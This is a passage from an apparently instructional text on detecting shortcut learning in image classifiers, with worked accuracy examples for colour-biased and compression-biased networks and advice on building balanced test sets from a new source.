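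If a frozen encoder has no classifier to test yet, the pos-same and neg-same arrangements that Ramos and colleagues devised can replace the swap test. The ResNet50 with both remedies would nearly pass, although its features still contain some traces of compression.

#### Testing on a new source

A new source may contain the same association. The hypothetical cat and dog network was right on 95 per cent of aligned pictures and 67 per cent of conflicting ones. If 95 per cent of the old test pictures were aligned, its accuracy was 93.6 per cent. On a new collection in which 90 per cent are aligned, its accuracy would be 92.2 per cent. This drop of only 1.4 points could be mistaken for success, although the network relies on colour as much as before.

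A network that still relies on compression traces may do well on pictures from a new source if those pictures lack the traces. For example, if the source shrinks every photograph until the traces disappear, the network may classify the faces by their mouths, then fail when a user uploads a large JPEG. A poor result may come from differences in age, pose or lighting between the sources, rather than from the traces.

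A new source is most informative when it contains both classes in every condition. For the smile network, a photographer could take a smiling and a neutral portrait of each person in one session and save each picture at both quality 95 and quality 50. The developer should report accuracy separately for each of the four groups, because a single average could hide the fact that the network labels most of the quality-50 faces "smiling".
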